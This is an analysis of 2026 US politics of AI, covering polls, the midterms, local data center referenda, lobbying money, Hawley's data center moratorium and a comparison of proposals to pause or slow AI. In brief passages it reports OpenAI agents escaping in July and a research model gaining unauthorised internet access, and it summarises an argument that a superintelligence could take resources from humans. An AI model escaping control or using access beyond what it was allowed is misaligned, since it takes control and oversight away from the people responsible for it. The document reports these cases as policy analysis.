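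Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 54% of Republicans thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. But only 17% of Republicans thought the country was ahead, while 30% thought China was. Trump has said that the United States need not slow AI development because it leads by a year or more, but many of his voters may oppose slowing it because they think the country is behind.

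### Safety reviews, state laws and jobs

Republican support for restraint is higher when the question proposes a test. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should put the most capable models through a "formal review process" before wide release. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64% of the Republicans were in favor. The question did not mention a delay, a cost or an official who could refuse a release, so 64% is probably the upper end of Republican support for the approval scheme that Trump's allies had requested in May.

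A vaguer question produced an even larger majority in mid-September. The poll memo *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation. Yet 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, only 18% disapproved, and 42% were not sure. Most of those who wanted safety first evidently did not think Trump was failing to provide it.

Three 2025 surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption, found strong opposition in both parties to stopping states from regulating AI. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 people, with extra samples in Michigan and five Republican states. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and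 homes.

In an experiment, Toscano and Stone also told each respondent about one congressional candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws. In Democratic states, Republican voters favored such candidates.

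This pattern makes sense if people care about which legislature governs them. Republicans who support state regulation are trusting lawmakers they helped elect if they live in Tennessee, but their opponents if they live in California. The pattern also undercuts Toscano and Stone's conclusion that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners", since preemption won over some Republicans in their own experiment. They concede that what people say about changing their vote deserves some skepticism.

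Republicans worry about jobs almost as much as Democrats do. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to protect workers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who imagines driverless trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night. Politico found that 51% of Trump's non-MAGA voters and 42% of his MAGA voters fear AI will destroy more jobs than it creates. In the January survey, 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, as Senator Hawley had proposed at the National Conservatism Conference. A reporting rule would not slow AI development, but it would produce the evidence that both sides of the jobs debate lack.

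The parties differ more on extinction. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of all Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but being concerned is a much lower bar than seeing a high risk.

| Poll | Question or answer | Republicans | Democrats |
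|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters (Star-Telegram) | Support formal review before wide release | 64% | 76% |
| Pew, 22–28 June, 3,488 adults (Pew Research Center) | Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | 54% | 34% |
| 15–16 September, 1,007 likely voters (*Trump and AI*) | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?": safety | 73% | 80% |
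| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% |
| ABC, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults (The Pulse of NH) | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 54% | 80% |
| Same poll | Oppose a new data center in own community | 58% | 81% |

Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, concluded from the Politico figures that Republican voters did not accept the idea that having no regulation was best, but also that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". The polls support both conclusions.

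### Did AI decide the midterm elections?

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data center in their community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

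The 56% figure overstates how many votes the issue moved. In the same exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares these figures with a national TrueDot.ai survey, conducted just before the election, in which 3% of 1,952 registered voters named data centers as their most important issue.

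TrueDot also tested how much the wording matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, just 33% said data centers had influenced them. People who are asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least somewhat.

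OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in the smaller number. Climate Power, which campaigned on data centers, had the opposite interest. It commissioned a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The TrueDot experiment is still the better evidence, because anyone can see how its two questions differ and the random split rules out most other explanations for the gap.

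In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, as did 87% of Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by two survey researchers, found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. But some of these opponents may have turned against data centers because a Democrat they already liked was campaigning against the centers.

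Campaign results were mixed. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after running advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The article suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could not stand out by opposing them.

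Some Republicans turned against data center construction late in the campaign and still lost. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August he paused grid approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, and in September he halted environmental permits for them. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the permit halt was "in name only", and she won. Mike Rogers, the Trump ally who had called for slower AI development, also backed a moratorium on data centers and lost in Michigan. Republicans did so badly that year that both men might have lost whatever they said about AI.

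### Forty-seven local votes

The clearest results came from towns and counties. Lundry tracked 47 local measures on data centers in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47 and took about 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's decision to rezone land for data centers, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

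Other counts differ slightly. Reason lists 41 measures, two of which were decided in data centers' favor, while Talking Points Memo says restrictions passed in 40 of 41. Lundry's list includes nine measures whose ballot wording did not mention data centers, which may explain much of the difference.

Support for restrictions averaged 76% where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. The one defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. People seem more willing to refuse a building they can picture than to give officials a new procedure. That is a problem for anyone hoping to turn this anger into an approval scheme for AI models.

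Voters also oppose data centers more when they are closer to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. The referenda took place mostly where someone had proposed a data center or residents feared one, so they are poor evidence of what the whole country would accept.

The results are even weaker evidence of a wish to slow AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills (23%), followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid (15% each). Lundry concludes that data centers were the part of the rise in living costs that people could vote against. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent both voters' fear of being replaced by AI and the rising price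 of energy. Both motives were present, but bills seem to have mattered more.

### The money on each side

Two rival networks of political committees spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants one national set of rules in place of state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million between them, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Two former congressmen, one Democrat and one Republican, founded the other network, Public First, which opposes federal preemption of state laws and wants transparency rules for frontier AI companies.

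Public First also has industry money. According to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, reportedly on condition that none of the money went to elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Conservatives who suspect Amodei of wanting rules that suit Anthropic can point to these donations, though the same suspicion applies to the companies and investors funding the other side.

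Published totals for the two networks look contradictory because they count different things:

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $125 million | What Leading the Future says its whole network raised in the second half of 2025 |
| $50.3 million | What its main committee alone reported raising to the Federal Election Commission |
| $50.7 million | What both networks together spent on the 2026 primaries, by The Intercept's count |
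| $21.3 million | The part of that primary spending that went to one Democratic contest in Manhattan |
| $8.5 million | What both had spent on the general election by late October |

More than two-fifths of the primary money went to the Manhattan contest. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law. Its network spent about $8.2 million opposing him, and Public First's network spent about $13.2 million supporting him. He lost by about four points to a candidate who had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, so neither network can prove that it changed the result.

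After that, both networks held back. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. The Intercept attributes this to the industry seeing how unpopular data centers and AI had become. Politicians had reason to fear the industry's opposition in 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 its open support may have been a greater risk to them.

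### Hawley's moratorium

On 11 November, Hawley told his fellow Senate Republicans what to do with the six weeks left before they lost their majority. His list included defunding Planned Parenthood, suspending the gas tax and a "MORATORIUM on data centers". He was the first Republican senator to call for one (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*).

A spokesperson for Hawley said he wanted a moratorium until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing no increases in electricity rates, according to VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, which reproduces Merino's story. That reason has little to do with AI, and Hawley had been working on prices for months. He and Richard Blumenthal had sponsored the GRID Act, which would make data centers supply their own power and disclose how much they use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national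 data center moratorium?* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, by contrast, want a moratorium that lasts until Congress has passed broad legislation on AI.

Townhall (2026) accuses Hawley of trading long-term growth for short-term political gain. The column says the fear that data centers raise utility bills is based on exaggerated claims. It blames high bills on politicians who failed to modernize the grid and passed policies that raised power prices. It doubts that the same politicians will lower prices by blocking a new technology.

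The column includes no figures, and a new data center can raise or lower electricity prices. In a hypothetical example, a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million.

- If serving it adds $15 million in costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents, because more buyers share the fixed costs.
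- If serving it requires new power plants and lines that add $50 million, the average price rises to 12 cents.

Townhall would be right about the first town and Hawley about the second. But even in the second town, charging the data center the full $50 million could solve the problem by keeping everyone else's price at 10 cents. The GRID Act aims for much the same result without stopping construction. A moratorium is therefore a stronger measure than is needed to solve the price problem, unless its real purpose is to make Congress act.

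### Would it slow AI or move it?

A ban in one town mostly moves a project to another, but moving gets harder as more towns and states adopt bans. The economist Daniel Lacalle, an opponent of moratoriums, estimates in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, and that the Texas pause alone put almost 20% of the planned American total at risk of delay. He compares the $198 billion with this year's AI investment of $690 billion to $725 billion. This comparison overstates the effect, because a project's full cost is spread over several years and a delayed project may still go ahead.

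Companies could not avoid a national moratorium by moving to another state, but they could build abroad. Trump has threatened to penalize American companies that do so, which might prevent that too. Together, Hawley's moratorium and Trump's penalties would slow AI more than either man seems to intend.

A 100-megawatt data center takes about 24 months to build in the United States, by Lacalle's figures, so a halt to new approvals would take about that long to cause a shortage. A halt to construction already under way would cause one sooner. In either case, companies could put newer chips into existing buildings, or serve fewer customers and reserve computing power for training. The largest training run needs perhaps 100,000 chips, by Peter Barnett's estimate, and the biggest companies already have many more. A moratorium would therefore limit the use of AI, and later the size of new models,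 more than it would limit the next model.

Lacalle's strongest objection to a moratorium concerns China. He reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a lead of about seven to one, and that China's AI computing capacity grew by 146% in a year. If China kept up that pace while American capacity stood still, the lead would shrink to about three to one after one year and disappear in a little over two. This is close to the worst case, because American companies would finish some projects and upgrade others. Lacalle himself says China is short of advanced chips, and an American building ban would not give it any. A moratorium of a few months would reduce America's lead only a little, but one without an end date could eliminate most of it.

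Hawley's version would also end too soon for anyone who wants slower AI. If companies agreed to pay for their own power, they would meet his condition and could resume building at full speed, and the industry would be rid of its most unpopular side effect.

### After Hawley's call

Senate Republicans advanced the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state utility commissions to hold hearings and consider making large data centers cover their own electricity costs. The commissions would not have to adopt such a rule, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), so the bill falls well short of the guarantee that Hawley wants.

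Congress has also begun to argue about the administration's plan to build data centers on public land, partly to get around local bans. Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, tried to prohibit this by amending a bipartisan bill on building permits, and Republicans blocked a vote on his amendment. Republicans in Washington were helping companies avoid the kind of local decision that many Republican voters had just made.

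States may move faster than Congress. New York's legislature is considering the first statewide ban, and Hinojosa has promised to turn Abbott's pause in Texas into a formal moratorium. In the House, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the new majority to prioritize a pause on AI development itself from its first day. Democrats will have 56 senators, and Hawley's vote would bring them to 57, three short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

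## How conservative calls compare with other calls to pause AI

Any pause Congress passed in 2027 would need mostly Democratic votes, and few Democrats share Senator Hawley's reasons for wanting one. Much of the pressure to stop or slow AI comes from outside the right, including from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, from the left and, since September 2026, from the AI companies.

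### A worldwide halt to prevent extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

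1. Engineers grow an AI by adjusting its numbers until it performs well, so they do not choose what it ends up pursuing.
2. The goals it acquires will only roughly resemble the ones its makers intended. Evolution favored people who had many children, and people went on to invent birth control.
3. A superintelligence with goals of its own would want resources that humans use, and would be able to take them.
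4. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.

Opponents mostly dispute the last step. Dario Amodei thinks engineers can learn from weaker systems first, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that studying a model too weak to take over cannot show how a model will behave once it is strong enough. Each side can cite the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI learned from it with little harm done, but the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to a press release from Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

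Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every large collection of advanced chips. They suggest that the limit on owning chips without supervision be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes powerful AI easier to build. Countries that signed the agreement would have to be ready to bomb a data center that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed.

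The halt would be long but not necessarily permanent. In 2023 Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years. Other safety advocates ask for less. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, supporting "a temporary, global pause" on frontier research.

Geoffrey Miller's argument about survival is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and he also wants a global shutdown. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that he might allow one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and kept from learning to talk or plan. Gregory Conti, who objects to machines that imitate people, would have little reason to oppose such a system.

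### The left's ban, moratorium and lawsuit

Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause in his bill with Greg Casar would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill is ten times higher. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about twice as many operations as the Sanders–Casar threshold, so the pause would cover even models the size of GPT-4, the model that prompted the 2023 letter.

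After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development began, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The approval requirement would apply earlier than the rule Humans First requested, which covered only deployment.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The first of the six, according to Reason, is the ability to automate AI research and development or to speed it up greatly. The ban covers possessing or funding such a system, as well as using it inside a company, and the criminal penalties apply to people who were reckless, even if they did not mean to break the law. The sponsors say that today's models can automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw current frontier models, even if the sponsors don't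 intend that. Better drafting could fix this, for example by prohibiting AI that runs research without human approval of each new model.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. There is evidence that the problem is growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

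Sanders's data center bill is older and is as much about jobs and wealth as safety. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products, preventing job losses from AI and sharing the industry's wealth. New centers could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and they would have to create union jobs. Hawley's moratorium would end once Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise.

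The Sanders bill would also stop companies from getting around the moratorium by upgrading existing centers.

On 12 November, Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit requires no new agency or vote in Congress, but a judge would have to decide how fast an entire industry may move. A broad federal preemption law might have overridden the state laws behind the suit.

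### Amodei's slowdown and OpenAI's pauses

Amodei does not want AI development to stop. "Pacing does not mean halting," he wrote in September. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 applies only if researchers were the ones who needed time. Peggy Noonan and Brad Littlejohn wanted a pause that year to give parents, schools and legislators time, which they could have used no matter how weak the models were. In September Amodei added that society also needs time to deliberate, though he still focuses mostly on the laboratories.

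Later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first and that it will bring great benefits, and said he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

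In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how it would discover that it could not. He also asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. This is a fair question, because a joint pause would remove the objection that China would keep going but not the objection that pausing gives up the benefits of AI. A conservative deciding whether to trust Amodei as an ally needs to know which objection matters more to him.

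Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators "with employee-like access", according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" but seems to have meant something narrower. He added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding them would ease Littlejohn's worries about homes and schools but not Yudkowsky's fear of a superintelligence escaping.

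OpenAI has paused some of its own work. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI disclosed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

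The pauses support JD Vance and David Sacks's argument that a company can stop when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, decided for itself how long to pause and resumed within two weeks, and no rule required its rivals to wait. Sanders's office said in a press release that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to halt or delay work that outpaced their safeguards, and Sanders sees those promises as a reason for a law.

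### The calls side by side

The table compares these proposals with those of four conservatives. It leaves out the lawsuit, which is a request for a court order, not a policy proposal.

| Who is calling | Harm feared | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | Treaties and China | Would a provably safe superintelligence be acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human extinction | Training and research that could lead to superintelligence | Until the danger is solved, perhaps decades | An international authority, with force as a last resort | A treaty that includes China | Yes |
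| Sanders and Casar | Loss of control, job losses, the power of "oligarchs" | Superintelligence; advanced AI for now | Permanently; advanced AI until a new department writes rules | The new department, with prison terms | A treaty, plus export controls | No, under the bill |
| Amodei | Loss of control, misuse, economic disruption | Nothing, but frontier development would slow | While safety work catches up | Outside evaluators at first, then a law | Talks with China, plus export controls | Yes, it is his aim |
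| Miller | Extinction and the ruin of education, work, marriage and religion | All development of superintelligence | No end given | Governments, helped by social stigma | A global ban that includes China | No |
| Bannon | The companies' power and a downside nobody understands | In 2025, AI itself; in 2026, unrestricted development | No end given | The president | No exchange of chips, knowledge or researchers | Unclear, but not under its present builders |
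| Conti | The end of a free society | The spread of human-like AI; the pursuit of superintelligence | Permanently | The state | Treaties are useful but miss the main danger | No |
| Littlejohn | Change faster than people can adjust | Hasty development and release | Until laws and customs adapt | Mostly legislatures | Expects the race to continue | Only for uses that respect human dignity |

### If someone proved it safe

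If researchers proved that a superintelligence would always obey its owners, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a halt, and Amodei would want companies to build it. Miller would lose his argument about survival but keep his others.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If life without superintelligence is worth 0 and an uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −1,000, a safety advocate who values a controlled one at +100 should support building it once the chance of control exceeds about 91%. A conservative who thinks superintelligence would take the purpose out of work and family might value even a controlled one at −50, and so would oppose building it even if control were certain.

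This helps explain Miller's impatience with safety researchers. If they succeeded, he would lose the one argument he shares with most people who want a halt.

Controlling a superintelligence also does not settle who gives it orders. One that never disobeyed would make its owner more powerful than one that sometimes refused, so Bannon and Sanders would both have more reason to fear the companies if the engineers succeeded. Conti's fear of rulers who no longer need their citizens would remain, and so would the religious objection, since people could worship an obedient machine.

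Some conservatives could accept a safe superintelligence under strict limits. One confined to designing drugs would not become anyone's romantic partner and would take few jobs, and Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wanted AI to speed up cures. Miller could reply that its owners would soon use it for other work, since it could do every other job too. His objection would then depend on whether governments can enforce limits on use, and he would need to explain why a government able to ban superintelligence worldwide could not also restrict it to medicine.

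The left's ban is harder to classify. It has no expiry date, but the sponsors mostly defend it by saying that nobody can control a superintelligent machine. A proof of safety would undercut that defense but not address their concerns about jobs and oligarchs. Some of the bill's supporters seem to want a shorter ban than the text provides. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed a ban as "a positive change for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. Even a "permanent" ban could be repealed if supporters of superintelligence won a vote in a later Congress.

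Safety advocates and social conservatives would also disagree about how to use a halt, even if both supported it for years. Yudkowsky has argued that the best hope is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that they can work out how to control AI. Rachel Bovard, who attacked gene-edited babies at the National Conservatism Conference, would be unlikely to accept that.

### How far the alliances reach

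Conservatives and safety advocates were in contact before September 2026. According to Miller, Joe Allen interviewed Nate Soares for Bannon's *War Room* a year earlier. Miller complained that safety advocates mostly lean left and neglect possible allies on the right. The Pro-Human Assembly later put Bannon and Sanders on the same stage.

Bannon and Sanders want different methods, though. Bannon thinks Congress would take too long, and told the assembly, "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). Sanders wants a statute and a treaty with Xi Jinping. Bannon also says "We're not doomers", which separates him from Yudkowsky, whose case for a halt rests on the prediction that everyone will die. A movement that rejects that prediction has less reason to accept what a worldwide halt would require, such as inspections of American data centers by foreigners.

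Conservatives disagree about treaties. Miller wants a global ban that includes China. Brendan Steinhauser, who signed the Humans First letter, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, Roll Call reported. Bannon, by contrast, would send Chinese researchers home. Steinhauser did not endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. He credited its sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

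Bannon and Sanders are much closer on chips than their speeches suggest. Sanders's data center bill would prohibit exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those it would require at home. Almost no country has such laws, so the ban would cover China and most American allies. Bannon wants to deny China chips so that America stays ahead, while Sanders wants to stop companies from moving abroad to escape American rules. Both would support a ban on chip exports to China until China passed rules like Sanders's, after which only Bannon would still have a reason to support it.

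Distrust of the companies is probably the most widely shared view. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. National Review's editors made a similar complaint from the right, but concluded that Washington should not intervene in frontier AI development. Karpf wants to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

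Some critics on the left, like some on the right, do not believe superintelligence is coming. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "the risk isn't the software" but the "technofascists" who control it, Common Dreams reported. She and Bannon could both vote to limit what companies do with existing AI, although she would presumably consider Trump, whom Bannon supports, one of the dangers.

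Populists also sometimes agree with Amodei without trusting him. Like Bannon, he publicly opposed the 2025 halt to state AI laws. In November Amodei wrote that any new federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

### What all of them could support

Limits on recursive self-improvement would slow AI more than any other measure with support on every side. Amodei wants a speed limit, Casar wants a prohibition, and Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which would forbid systems that improve themselves autonomously. Yudkowsky would regard a limit as too little but better than none. Limits are hard to define, since a company could satisfy a ban on fully autonomous research by having one person click "approve". Congress could require companies to report how much of their research AI performs, then use those figures to set a limit.

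Outside inspection has nearly as much support. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Populists who distrust him could accept this if the government chose the evaluators and protected them from dismissal. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets, which is a good reason to require that access by law. The White House accord of 29 September already calls for external auditors and states that codifying its measures may "eventually make sense", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A law on outside inspection could therefore take some of its text from the accord, which Trump signed.

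Chip controls have the best chance of passing soon. Amodei supports the three bills that senators attached to the defense bill, and the AI Overwatch Act (LegiScan, 2026) has sponsors from both parties. Safety advocates have their own use for chip tracking, but export controls alone would leave American companies free to race each other.

Liability for harm has unusually broad support because even opponents of a slowdown rely on it. Sacks says the fear of lawsuits makes companies careful. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and most voters in the Institute for Family Studies' survey wanted companies to be liable for harm to children. Congress could specify that companies can still be sued even if they comply with a federal safety rule. Sacks might resist the rule, but he would find it hard to object to keeping companies liable.

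These measures would do little to stop the uses of AI that Conti objects to. A company could report its research, admit inspectors, keep its chips in the country and pay for the harm it caused, and still sell a chatbot that writes a pastor's sermon or keeps a lonely man company. To stop those uses, Conti would have to persuade legislators, churches and customers who do not share his fear of superintelligence, and safety advocates would have little reason to help him.
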